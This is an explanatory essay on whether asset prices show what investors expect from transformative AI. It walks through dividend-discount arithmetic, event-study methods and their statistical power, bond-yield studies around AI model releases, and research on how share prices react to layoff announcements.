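# Do Stock Markets Price Transformative AI? What Event Studies of Job Cuts and Technology News Can Show

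## What would it mean for a share price to contain a forecast about AI?

A share gives its holder a claim on part of a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect the company to earn over the coming decades. Economists have long inferred beliefs from prices in other fields, and since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 some have tried to do the same for artificial intelligence. Their main tool is the event study, which compares how asset prices move around dated news with how they would normally have moved. The news might be the launch of a new AI model, or a company's announcement that AI lets it employ fewer people. Prices are attractive as evidence because investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money when they are wrong.

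### Transformative AI and profitable AI

The forecast that interests economists most is about "transformative AI". Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use the term for AI that has a large and sustained effect on living standards, either through what people can consume or through existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) counts AI as transformative if it pushes world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a much lower threshold. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it as growth in total factor productivity (the part of output that extra workers and machines do not account for) of at least three to five times the historical average.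 *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) instead defines it as AI that makes machines such close substitutes for workers that adding machines is enough to drive growth.

The threshold for calling AI transformative affects whether a forecast of it could be detected in prices. In the podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin said that 5% growth in the US economy would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates, whereas an expectation of 30% growth would push them far outside their normal range. Investors could therefore expect AI that meets the productivity definition without prices showing any sign of 30% growth.

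None of these definitions includes the profits of AI companies, which can rise without transformation. Halperin thinks it plausible that the next few years will resemble the late 1990s, with a surge in economic growth, though nowhere near 30%, and very fast revenue increases at AI companies. A company can also profit by taking customers from its rivals, which does little to raise living standards.

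AI could also be transformative without producing profits for shareholders. Chow and colleagues point out that if AI causes extinction, shares are worth nothing. If AI goes well, a government might nationalise the company that built it, or the company might have promised to give away profits beyond some limit. The developer might also not be listed on a stock exchange, in which case its prospects need not show up in any share index.

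A reader of the online essay in which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first listed these problems objected that chipmakers avoid some of them, because most are publicly traded, private rivals struggle to displace them, and they sell to whoever ends up building the AI. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had by then risen about 161% in under a year. The objection is right about ownership, but an ordinary profitable chip boom would also have raised Nvidia's share price, so the rise cannot show that investors expected more than that.

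### From dividends to a price

In the modern theory of asset prices, "price equals expected discounted payoff" (Cochrane and Moskowitz, *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*). A share's payoff is its dividends, the cash the company pays its owners. Investors discount this cash because they value a dollar next year less than a dollar today, and a risky dollar less than a safe one. The discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future cash, is a safe interest rate plus a premium for risk.

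Suppose a company will pay a dividend of D next year, the dividend will grow at a rate g every year after that, and investors discount at a rate r. The price is then the sum of all the marked-down payments:

P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as r is larger than g the terms shrink, and the whole series adds up to

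P = D/(r − g).

If a share pays a $4 dividend next year, its dividends grow 3% a year, and the discount rate is 8%, its price is $4 divided by 0.05, or $80. Next year's dividend contributes $3.70 of that, and the following year's dividend of $4.12 contributes $3.53. These contributions shrink so slowly that payments more than ten years away make up about $50 of the $80. Most of the share's price in 2026 therefore comes from dividends expected after 2036, which is why the price could contain a forecast about AI. Halperin puts the average wait for the stock market's payments, weighted by their value, at 10 or 20 years.

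Now let one number change at a time.

| What changes | Dividend (D) | Discount rate (r) | Growth (g) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $4 | 8% | 3% | $80 |
| Growth is faster | $4 | 8% | 4% | $100 |
| Capital is cheaper | $4 | 7% | 3% | $100 |
| $1 a share moves from wages to dividends | $5 | 8% | 3% | $100 |

The price rises by 25%, from $80 to $100, in all three cases, so you can't tell from the rise alone which of these very different changes caused it. Faster growth means that the company will produce and sell more. Cheaper capital may have nothing to do with the company or with AI, since the safe interest rate can fall for unrelated reasons. In the last row, the company makes what it made before, but a dollar a share that used to go to its staff each year now goes to its owners.

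Real news would probably change several of the numbers together. Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to replace labor would raise growth sharply and also lower the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers. Investors who expected this would have reason to raise their estimates of both g and D.

Investors would also have reason to revise the discount rate, r. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and when savings are scarcer, interest rates go up. If growth rises from 3% to 4% and the discount rate rises from 8% to 9%, the share is still worth $80. If the discount rate rises to 10% instead, the price falls to about $67, even though expected growth has risen.

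Whether shares rise or fall depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people move their spending from one year to another when interest rates change. In the simplest models, an elasticity below one makes r rise by more than g, so shares fall, and an elasticity above one makes shares rise. (Chow and colleagues state this rule backwards in one sentence, but their example, in which prices fall strongly at an elasticity of 0.1, is correct.) They add that macroeconomists often use values below one, while finance researchers typically use values above one. Economists could therefore disagree about whether the prospect of transformative AI should raise or lower the stock market.

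The formula assumes that growth stays constant forever, and it gives no finite price once g reaches r, so it can't combine 30% growth with an 8% discount rate. It is also sensitive to small changes in the gap between r and g. The gap is five percentage points in the example, and narrowing it by one point raises the price by a quarter.

### What efficient markets promise

The efficient market hypothesis is the usual starting point for judging whether the beliefs behind a price are well founded. In 1970, Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, defined an efficient market as one whose prices at each moment incorporate all available information about future values. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama Efficient Markets and the Nobel Prize* traces this to competition. If traders learn something that makes a share worth more than it costs, they buy it, and their buying raises the price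 until they can no longer profit from the information.

The efficient market hypothesis has three forms. In the weak form, as Econlib puts it, nobody can predict future returns from past returns or from other market data such as trading volume. In the semi-strong form, prices reflect all public information. In the strong form, they also reflect private information. The difference between the last two forms matters for AI because, as Andrews and Farboodi note, outside experts have had access to some models before their release. Under the semi-strong form, prices need not reflect what those experts know until the model comes out.

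In an efficient market, prices are hard to beat. An investor who reads that a new model is impressive should not expect to profit by buying AI shares the next morning, beyond the normal reward for bearing risk. But an efficient price can still turn out to be far off, because it reflects only the information available, and in 2026 there may be little information about the economy of 2040.

Efficiency also doesn't make prices easy to interpret. Fama has stressed for decades that nobody can test whether prices reflect all information without a model of what the price should be, including the return investors require for bearing risk. In an interview with Walker, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, he calls this the joint hypothesis problem. For the $100 share, an analyst who believes that investors discount at 8% will conclude that they expect growth of 4%. If they in fact discount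 at 7%, they expect only 3%, and the analyst has attributed to them optimism about AI that they don't hold. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) applies the point to claims of an AI bubble: when an AI share looks expensive, the market may have mispriced it, or the analyst's model may have left out growth opportunities or mispriced risk.

One way of getting the price of risk wrong is specific to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who fear that AI will displace them and buy AI shares as insurance, since the shares would pay off if that happened. They accept a lower return in exchange, much as homeowners accept that fire insurance loses them money on average. AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface, but the mechanism does not depend on who wrote it, and Andrews and Farboodi cite it as a possible reason for AI progress to raise share prices. If investors behave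 this way, some of the apparent enthusiasm in AI valuations is fear of displacement.

### Why bonds and shares carry different information

A safe bond's price depends on fewer unknowns than a share price. The US government sells bonds called TIPS whose payments rise with inflation, so buyers know in advance what the payments will be worth in real terms. Those real payments won't increase if AI succeeds, so when the bond's price moves, the discount rate must have moved.

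Andrews and Farboodi explain this using the stochastic discount factor, M, which is the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a particular future. M is high for futures in which people are poor and badly need the extra unit, and low for futures in which they are rich. An asset that pays Y at a later date costs E[M × Y] today, where E is the probability-weighted average over all possible futures. A share's payment Y is uncertain, so its price can change because M changed or because Y did. A safe bond pays exactly 1 in every future, so its price is E[M] and changes only when the average value investors place on an extra unit of consumption at that date changes.

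People usually quote bonds by their yield, the yearly return to someone who holds the bond until it matures. A bond that pays $100 in ten years yields 2% if it costs $82.03 today and 3% if it costs $74.41, so a bond's yield rises whenever its price falls.

If humanity goes extinct, M is zero because no one is left to enjoy the payment. A 1% chance of extinction before 2050 therefore takes 1% off the value of a payment due in 2050, whether it comes from a bond or a share. Andrews and Farboodi observe that extinction risk cancels out when the price of one asset is divided by the price of another that pays on the same date. If this ratio moves on AI news, something other than fear of extinction must be moving it.

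Even after researchers isolate the discount rate, they still have to explain why it changed. Chow and colleagues argue that the prospect of either an AI boom or extinction would raise real interest rates (rates after expected inflation), because both make saving less worthwhile. But in a model by the economist Caleb Maresca (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

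Unlike Treasury bonds, shares differ from one company to another, so comparing them can show which companies investors think will win or lose from AI. A change in the safe interest rate affects every company at once, so if one company's shares rise on a day when most others stand still, the cause is more likely to be something about that company. Treasury bonds are also a poor guide to whether a company's gains come at its workers' expense.

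### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether markets "believe in" AI often mix three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether prices react to AI news at all. An event study can answer this if the reaction is large enough to distinguish from ordinary daily price movements.

Another question is what belief a share price reaction reflects. Measurement alone can't settle this, because the same 25% rise could come from expectations of faster growth, a lower cost of capital or a shift of income from wages to profits. Distinguishing between them requires a model of prices, or a second asset whose price would respond differently under each explanation.

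*AGI and the EMH*, the January 2023 essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, separates what investors believe from whether they are right. Real interest rates on 30-year US bonds stood at 1.6% at the end of 2022, and the essay takes this to mean that investors did not expect transformative AI for at least 30 years. It concludes that either the investors were right and such AI is a long way off, or they were badly wrong and anyone who saw this could profit by betting that rates would rise. The price is the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires evidence from outside the market. Part of that evidence is how well such prices have predicted growth in the past, which Chow and colleagues examine by comparing real interest rates with growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Checking a forecast made today would take about as long.

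## How does an event study work, and how small an effect can it detect?

*Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) traces the method back to 1933, when James Dolley studied 95 stock splits, in which a company replaces each share with several cheaper ones. The price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26. But shares often rise because the whole market is rising, and a count of rises and falls can't separate that from the effect of the split.

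Eugene Fama and three co-authors largely solved this problem in 1969. For 940 stock splits, they removed from each share's return the part that the market's movement could explain. The remainder was positive on average in the months before the split and close to zero afterwards, so investors who bought after the split earned no unusual return. Event studies still work essentially this way, though most now use daily rather than monthly prices.

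### From a date to an abnormal return

The researcher first has to find out when investors learned the news. A story in Tuesday's newspaper may describe something traders already knew on Monday afternoon. If a company publishes its news after the stock exchange closes, its share price can't react until the next day. Researchers usually deal with this by counting two days, which together form the event window.

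Next, the researcher estimates how the share normally behaves, using an estimation window that is often the 120 or 250 trading days before the event window. The two windows should not overlap, because the estimate of normal behavior would then include some of the reaction and make it look less abnormal than it was.

On the estimation window the researcher fits the market model:

R = α + βRm + ε

R is the share's return on a given day, and Rm is the whole market's return that day, which researchers usually measure with a broad index such as the S&P 500. β (beta) is how far the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. α (alpha) is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move. ε (epsilon) is the part of the return that the other terms don't account for, including the effect of the company's own news.

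Suppose a software company announces that AI agents now handle most of its customer support. Its β is 1.2 and its α is close enough to zero to ignore. On the day of the announcement, the market rises 1% and the company's shares rise 4.2%. The model predicts a rise of 1.2 × 1% = 1.2%, so the abnormal return is 4.2% − 1.2% = 3%.

Taking out the market's movement removes only about 10% of the daily variance in an average US share's return, according to *Using Daily Stock Returns* (Brown and Warner, 1985). It helps more with large companies. In MacKinlay's sample of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, the market model cut the uncertainty of the estimates by a fifth to a quarter, compared with assuming that each share earns its average return every day.

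Researchers can add other influences to the model, such as the returns of an industry or of small companies. MacKinlay expects little gain from this unless the companies in the sample resemble each other, and in AI studies they often do. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski ranked companies by AI beta, which is how strongly a share price moves with growth in the use of AI. In the five days around model releases by the leading AI companies, high-beta shares beat low-beta shares by 1.7%. The gap fell to 0.9% once they allowed for company size, recent price momentum and other general influences on returns.

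### Telling a reaction from noise

Whether 3% is a lot depends on how much the share moves on an ordinary day. The researcher measures this as the standard deviation of ε in the estimation window. If it is 2% and the daily noise follows a bell curve, about one ordinary day in twenty has an abnormal return of more than 3.92% (1.96 standard deviations) in either direction. By the conventional test, a reaction is statistically significant only if it exceeds that threshold.

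The software company's 3% movement is not statistically significant, because movements at least that large, in either direction, occur on about 13% of ordinary days. The announcement may have raised the company's value by 3%, by more, or not at all, and a single event is rarely enough to tell which.

Averaging over many events cancels much of the noise, because the noise in one company's return is unrelated to the noise in another's on a different day. For N independent events, the noise in the average is the noise in one event divided by the square root of N. MacKinlay's main example uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 Dow companies between 1989 and 1993. In 189 of them the company beat analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5%, and the average abnormal return that day was 0.97%. That is much smaller than 3%, but it is more than nine times its standard error (the noise in the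 average) of 0.10%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The average abnormal return was −0.68% when companies missed the forecast by more than 2.5%, and close to zero when they came within 2.5% of it.

When a reaction may last several days, researchers add up the abnormal returns over the window to get the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. Abnormal returns of 3%, −0.5% and 0.8% on three successive days give a CAR of 3.3%. Each extra day adds its own noise, so the noise in a CAR grows with the square root of the number of days.

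### The smallest effect a study can find

A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. With the conventional test, an effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error to reach that power: 1.96 to pass the significance line, and another 0.84 so that it still passes when the noise happens to pull the other way. For an average over N companies and a window of L days, this gives

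smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × σ × √L × √([1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N)

where σ is the daily noise in one share and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the noise in one company's return and the noise in another's. The part with ρ comes from a formula in Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*. With daily noise of 2%, four study designs compare as follows.

| Design | Standard error of the average | Smallest average effect found 80% of the time |
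|---|---|---|
| One company, one day | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| 30 companies, each on a different day | 0.37% | 1.0% |
| 30 companies, all on the same day, correlation 0.2 | 0.95% | 2.7% |
| 30 companies at different times, 30-day windows | 2.0% | 5.6% |

Thirty events with 30-day windows are no more informative than a single event on a single day, because the longer window adds as much noise as averaging across the events removes.

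When all the companies get the news on the same day, adding more companies soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.2, a study of 3,000 companies would still miss average effects below about 2.5%. A researcher who ignored the correlation and treated the 30 companies as independent would report a significant reaction about 45% of the time when there was none, instead of the intended 5%. A correlation of 0.2 is too high for companies picked at random, but Kothari and Warner note that abnormal returns move together more among companies in the same industry, such as chipmakers or software companies on the day of an AI release.

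Brown and Warner checked the method on real prices. They drew 250 samples of 50 random US shares and gave each share a random "event" date between 1962 and 1979, so any reaction the test found would be a false positive. The market model found one in 4.4% of the samples, close to the 5% expected by chance. When they added 1% to every share's return on its event date, the test detected it in 80% of the samples. When they instead added the 1% on an unknown day within an 11-day window, the test detected it in only 13%.

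The 2% daily noise in these calculations suits a large, steady company. Kothari and Warner put the average daily noise for US-listed shares between 1990 and 2002 at 5.3%. The figure was 1.4% for the calmest tenth and 11.8% for the most volatile. At 5.3%, a study of thirty independent one-day events can detect an average effect only if it is about 2.7% or larger. So when a study finds no significant reaction to AI news, the first thing to check is how large a reaction it could have detected.

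### Prices move only on the surprise

Suppose that a reorganisation around AI would raise a company's value by 10%, from $100 a share to $110, and that investors are already 70% sure it will happen. The share then costs 0.7 × $110 + 0.3 × $100 = $107. When the company confirms the plan, the price goes to $110. Investors see a move of $3, or 3% of the original value, on news of a change worth $10. In general,

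price reaction = (1 − p) × V

where V is what the change is worth and p is how likely investors already thought it was. The other $7 entered the price earlier, perhaps in small steps on days that no researcher would list as events.

A researcher can't calculate V from the reaction alone without knowing p. A 3% reaction could come from a complete surprise worth 3%, a change worth 10% that investors were 70% sure of, or a change worth 30% that they were 90% sure of. Good news can even lower a share price, as when investors have priced in a gain of $10 and the company announces one of $4.

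The earnings example avoids most of this difficulty because analysts publish forecasts, so MacKinlay could measure the surprise directly. Few such forecasts exist for AI. Andrews and Farboodi, who study bond yields around model releases, use Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. They sort the releases by whether the typical forecast date for general artificial intelligence moved closer or further away. They also rank them by how far the date moved and test whether the changes in yields follow the same order.

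Differences in p can also distort comparisons between companies. Analysts follow large companies closely, so investors are more likely to expect those companies' announcements. If small companies' shares react more strongly to news about AI, the news may matter more to those companies, or it may have surprised more investors.

Leaks have the same effect as good forecasting. The research group METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Björkegren (2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*) notes that betting on the release week of GPT-5 began to shift four days ahead. Researchers can allow for leaks by starting the event window earlier, but this adds noise. Any reaction to leaks before the window is still left out, so the measured reaction is too small.

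A drift in a share's price before an announcement can come from a poor estimate of its normal return rather than from a leak. Shares about to join the S&P 500 index tend to rise before the announcement, and many people have attributed this to traders guessing what is coming. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) finds that the rise came from a poor estimate of the normal return, because it disappeared when each share was compared with a mix of other shares that had previously moved like it.

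### Other news and badly chosen dates

Companies often announce several things at once. If the software company publishes its quarterly results on the same morning as its AI announcement, the 3% reflects both, and no formula can separate the two effects. Researchers can drop such cases, but that leaves them with fewer events. A shorter window keeps out some unrelated news, but *Identification, Estimation and Inference in High-Frequency Event Study Regressions* (Casini and McCloskey, 2025) shows that even a half-hour window doesn't by itself guarantee that a study measures the announcement's effect.

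Averaging cancels out the effects of other news only if that news is unrelated to the timing of the event, and companies choose their timing. For example, managers might announce job cuts when they know sales are weakening, and investors may guess this. The price then reacts both to the cuts and to what they reveal about sales. Kothari and Warner call this self-selection, and it can make the average reaction a poor guide to how the same decision would affect another company's share price.

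Researchers can also go wrong by choosing the dates after looking at the prices. A share with 2% daily noise will have an abnormal return beyond 3.92% in either direction on about 12 trading days a year from noise alone. In 2026, most of those days will also have an AI story in the news, so a researcher who starts from the price moves can then appear to show that AI news moves the share. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the rule for choosing events first. Andrews and Farboodi, for example, use every major update to the main models of four AI companies, which they choose by position on a public ranking.

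Many AI studies compare companies around a single date, such as the release of ChatGPT, to see whether those with more AI exposure did better or worse. This design produces far more false alarms than the usual test implies. *Past is Prologue* (Cohn, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a "Blood Moon" lunar eclipse in January 2019. Companies that invested heavily had significantly lower returns than others that day, but the link between investment and returns was significant on 49% of all trading days that year. On any given day, some news favors one type of company over another, and the standard test ignores this.

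For some characteristics, such as company size and cash holdings, Cohn and colleagues found significant differences on nearly half of all days, even with a test that should give a false alarm only 1% of the time. They propose running the same comparison on each of about 200 periods before the event and checking whether the event's result stands out. They cite Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang's study of the ChatGPT release as an example of the single-date design, although AI exposure is not among the characteristics Cohn and colleagues test.

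An error in β also matters more when the market moves sharply. If the software company's true β is 1.5 and the researcher uses 1.2, the abnormal return is off by 0.3 percentage points when the market rises 1% and by 1.8 points when it rises 6%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu re-examined a study that had found large gains for companies with ties to Timothy Geithner, whose nomination as US Treasury secretary became public during the 2008 financial crisis. The gains disappeared under the synthetic control method, which replaces the market model with a mix of other shares that tracked each company before the event.

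It isn't clear that researchers should always switch. *Does the market model provide a good counterfactual for event studies* compares the methods on simulated data and on mergers, and finds that synthetic matching does no better than the market model. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu themselves find the traditional method reliable when windows are short and events fall at random times. A study of a single dramatic day in a volatile market has a short window, but the event's timing isn't random.

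### Tests for AI model releases

A more basic problem with using the market model to look for signs of transformative AI is that it removes any effect common to all companies. When the software company's share rose 4.2%, the researcher attributed 1.2 points to the market. If the market rose because of a new AI model, those 1.2 points were also a reaction to AI. News that raised every share in line with its β would produce no abnormal returns, however large the rise. The market model can still be used to find the winners and losers from AI.

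One way around this is to drop the benchmark and compare raw price changes on AI dates with those on other dates. Andrews and Farboodi do this with government bonds. But their event windows overlap because AI companies release models so often. They use 30 release dates in a little over three years, 16 of them in 2025, and each window runs from 30 trading days before a release to 30 days after. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February, so the 27th is day 3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and day 0 for GPT-4.5.

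Andrews and Farboodi handle the overlap with a regression, a method Björkegren had applied to an earlier version of their study. It estimates the typical change in yields on each day relative to a release, from day −30 to day 30. The predicted change for 27 February includes the day-0 and day-3 estimates, plus those for any other release whose window covers that date. Adding up the daily estimates gives the total change over the window, much like a CAR. The method assumes that every release has the same pattern of effects and that overlapping effects add together. Andrews and Farboodi accept that these assumptions may not be quite true, but they prefer an imperfect correction to none.

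They then have to judge whether the total is larger than chance would produce. The textbook test needs many independent events, which they don't have, so they use a permutation test. A computer picks 30 placebo dates at random, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, runs the whole regression on them, and repeats the process 5,000 times. If, in 100 of the 5,000 runs, yields fell at least as far as they did around the real releases, a fall that large has a 2% chance of arising by luck. Doubling this to count movements in either direction gives a p-value of about 4%. The comparison allows for central bank decisions, inflation figures and other news because the placebo dates contain the usual amount of it.

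The permutation test assumes that the release dates within each year are as good as random, which fails if one company brings a launch forward because a rival has just released something. The time-shift test relaxes this assumption by keeping the real release dates, with their clusters and gaps, and shifting the entire history of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. Andrews and Farboodi repeat the regression at each shift and see how unusual the result is at the true alignment. This test instead assumes that daily changes in yields behave in much the same way throughout the period. It also requires 199 days of data after the last release, so they had to leave out every model released after 7 July 2025, which made effects harder to detect.

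Running many tests also raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Andrews and Farboodi test bonds of many maturities, so they also compute a single p-value for all of them together. They compare the most extreme change among the real bonds with the most extreme change in each placebo run, which makes a chance move in one bond less likely to produce a significant result. In their data, the fall in yields stayed significant after this correction for windows of 15 days on either side of a release, but not for windows of 30 days.

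None of these tests can show whether the researchers chose the right list of events. Björkegren compiled a list of 47 releases, about half of them open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The average reaction of bond yields over the longer list was close to zero.

### What a price reaction leaves open

Even a clean, significant reaction shows only that investors changed their minds, not what they now believe. Suppose some advance in AI would add 10% to a company's value. If the release of a new model raises the share price by about 3%, investors may have moved from thinking the advance impossible to giving it a 30% chance, or from 70% to certainty. To estimate how likely investors now think the advance is, an economist has to start from the price itself and make assumptions about discount rates and future profits.

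Event studies are also poor at measuring long-run effects. This might not matter in an efficient market, where the price should reflect the expected long-run consequences within days. But if investors take months to understand a new technology, the researcher needs a long window, which makes effects harder to detect. By Kothari and Warner's calculation, six shares of average volatility are enough to detect a 10% reaction that arrives on one known day. If the same 10% arrives gradually over six months, 200 shares give only a 65% chance of detecting it. Errors in the normal return also add up over a long window. Fama found that most reported long-run anomalies tend to disappear after reasonable changes in technique.

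Much of the market's reaction to AI may fall between dated events. Borri and colleagues removed every week with a major model release from their sample, and shares with a high AI beta still beat those with a low one by 0.34% a week. Investors may have been gradually learning which companies AI would help, or the gap may be a reward for holding riskier shares. An event study can't distinguish these explanations because those weeks contain no dated event to study.

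## How did share prices react to job cuts before AI was given as the reason?

Companies usually announce job cuts on a particular day, so cuts are easier to study than the gradual spread of a technology. Economists have published event studies of job cuts since 1990, and by 2023 there were at least 78. These studies are the baseline for judging how share prices react to AI-linked cuts.

Studies of thousands of job-cut announcements have mostly found a small fall in share prices, although many people believe that investors welcome layoffs. *Executive Excess 1996* (1996), by the Institute for Policy Studies, a liberal think tank in Washington, includes the heading "Wall Street Rewards Downsizing". It looked at the 22 companies that cut the most jobs in 1995 and found that 17 of their share prices rose or stayed the same on the day of the announcement.

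### Why a cut can move the price either way

A job cut lowers the company's future wage bill, which should raise its profits at the expense of the people who lose their jobs. It may also be a sign that managers, who see orders and budgets that outsiders don't, expect less business.

In the earlier example, an $80 share pays a $4 dividend, with a discount rate of 8% and growth of 3%. If a job cut saves enough in wages to raise the dividend by 20 cents and nothing else changes, the price rises 5%, to $84. But if the cut also leads investors to lower their estimate of growth to 2.75%, the price stays at $80, which is $4.20 divided by 0.0525. If investors had learned of the slowdown a month earlier, the share would already have dropped to about $76, and the same cut would have raised it by 5%, back to $80.

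Wertheim and Robinson, in *Market Reactions To Company Layoffs*, call the bad-news reading the financial distress hypothesis and the cost-saving reading the potential benefit hypothesis. They argue that a single announcement can have both effects, and that the price movement then shows only their sum.

Job cuts also cost money at first. Eshghi and Astvansh (2023), in *Stock investors' reaction to layoff announcements*, name severance pay, the loss of what departing staff knew, and poorer work from those who stay. Capelle-Blancard and Couderc, in *How Do Shareholders Respond to Downsizing?*, find that the share price reaction was roughly one to two percentage points worse when a company also announced it was setting money aside to pay for the cuts.

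### The average reaction

Worrell, Davidson and Sharma (1991) ran one of the first event studies of layoffs, using just under 200 announcements that the *Wall Street Journal* reported between 1979 and 1987. The average abnormal return was −0.4% over the three days centered on the announcement. Hallock (1998), in *Layoffs, Top Executive Pay, and Firm Performance*, found an average of −0.3% for 1,287 announcements from 1987 to 1995.

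Farber and Hallock (2008), in *The Changing Relationship Between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices*, searched the *Wall Street Journal* index for every job cut between 1970 and 1999 at any company that had ever been in the Fortune 500. They matched 4,273 announcements to share prices. The average three-day CAR was −0.315%, more than four times its standard error. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of about $30 million.

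| Decade | Announcements | Average three-day CAR | Standard error | Average with no other company news nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 1,529 | −0.59% | 0.11% | −0.91% |
| 1980s | 1,533 | −0.24% | 0.12% | −0.61% |
| 1990s | 1,211 | −0.06% | 0.15% | −0.23% |

The last column excludes the announcements, about two-thirds of the total, that came within ten days of dividend or earnings news or within 100 days after another job cut at the same company. The remaining announcements are easier to interpret, and the average share price reaction to them was more negative in every decade.

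By the 1990s, neither average was distinguishable from zero, but investors may still have reacted to the announcements. With a standard error of 0.15%, even 1,211 announcements are too few to reliably detect an average effect smaller than about 0.4%.

It is unclear why the negative reaction faded. Eshghi and Astvansh think investors came to expect cuts, so announcements surprised them less. Farber and Hallock tested this idea by checking whether reactions became less spread out, as they should have if announcements contained less news. The standard deviation of reactions instead rose from 4.4% in the 1970s to 5.3% in the 1990s. The test isn't decisive, since a general rise in share volatility could have hidden the effect.

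The negative reactions came mostly from manufacturers. Outside manufacturing, the average reaction was about +0.15% in each of the three decades, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The baseline for judging AI-linked cuts at software and service companies is therefore closer to zero than to −0.3%.

Negative reactions had faded, but the average was still below zero after 2000. In *CEO Social Preferences and Layoffs*, Guenzel, Hamilton and Malmendier (2023) collected more than 12,000 layoff announcements by US companies between 2002 and 2020 and found an average reaction of −0.3%. Their sample includes many companies smaller than those in the Fortune 500, so the figure doesn't show that reactions became more negative again.

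Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, also find a small average fall. Capelle-Blancard and Couderc cover 41 studies with about 15,000 announcements in 14 countries, and estimate an average reaction of −0.19% to −0.23%. None of the 41 found a significantly positive three-day reaction for its full sample. Eshghi and Astvansh cover 78 studies with 34,594 announcements, and estimate −0.55%. Their average appears to weight every sample equally, whereas Capelle-Blancard and Couderc give more weight to precise estimates, which mostly come from large samples.

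The true average reaction may be even closer to zero, because journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results. Capelle-Blancard and Couderc checked 122 estimates and found that 33 differed from the average at the 5% significance level, when chance alone should produce about six. Some of the excess must come from real differences between types of cut, but their tests also suggest that studies with negative results were more likely to be published. One of their corrected averages is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though other tests still point to a small fall.

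Share prices do not generally rise when companies announce layoffs, but reactions vary so much that between 40% and 50% of companies do see a rise, according to *Competitors' Stock Price Reaction to Mass Layoff Announcements*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Journalists can therefore easily find examples that lead people to believe investors usually welcome job cuts.

The think tank's count also made price rises look more meaningful than they were. It ignored the market's overall movement in a year when US shares rose by about a third, and it grouped unchanged prices with rises. Prices often ended the day unchanged because US exchanges then quoted them in steps of an eighth of a dollar. A typical share therefore had a better than even chance of being counted as rewarded on an ordinary day in 1995. Seventeen out of 22 is still somewhat high, and investors may have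 liked some of those cuts, but the count covered only the largest cuts of one boom year.

### What the company's stated reason reveals

To separate the two readings, researchers usually sort cuts by the company's stated reason. A cut blamed on weak demand should be bad news, while one meant to improve efficiency should be good news, or at least less bad. Farber and Hallock took the reasons from the newspaper articles.

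| Reason given | Share of cuts, 1970s | Average three-day CAR, 1970s | Share of cuts, 1990s | Average three-day CAR, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | 47% | −0.86% | 31% | −0.41% |
| Costs | 14% | −0.87% | 22% | +0.29% |
| Reorganisation | 9% | −0.11% | 24% | +0.20% |
| Plant closing | 8% | −0.04% | 8% | −1.50% |
| Other | 16% | −0.28% | 10% | +0.45% |
| None found | 5% | −0.11% | 4% | +0.75% |

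Weak-demand cuts became less common and efficiency cuts more common, but this explains little of why reactions became milder. If each type of cut had kept its 1970s reaction and only the mix had changed, the average would have gone from −0.59% to −0.52%, whereas it actually went to −0.06%. Most of the improvement came from milder reactions to the same types of cut. Investors in the 1970s disliked cuts blamed on costs as much as cuts blamed on weak demand, and by the 1990s they no longer did.

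Other studies find larger differences between reasons. Eshghi and Astvansh divide cuts into "reactive" cuts, which respond to falling demand or financial trouble, and "proactive" cuts, which aim to lower costs or improve the organisation. The average reaction was −1.40% for reactive cuts and +0.13% for proactive cuts, and the second figure is not significantly different from zero. Capelle-Blancard and Couderc report a much wider gap in the study by Worrell and his co-authors, with −5.6% for companies in distress and +3.6% for cuts that were part of a restructuring. Across the literature as a whole, though, share prices show roughly no reaction to efficiency cuts.

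The reason a company gives for job cuts is weak evidence of the real one, because managers choose what to say and have a motive to talk about efficiency. Eshghi and Astvansh advise them to do so, citing Meta, which said in November 2022 that it was cutting 11,000 jobs to become leaner and more efficient, and whose shares rose 5%. If most companies follow this advice, investors will learn very little from the word "efficiency". An admission of weak demand remains more informative, since a company has little to gain by inventing one. The same caution applies when a company says AI has made the jobs unnecessary.

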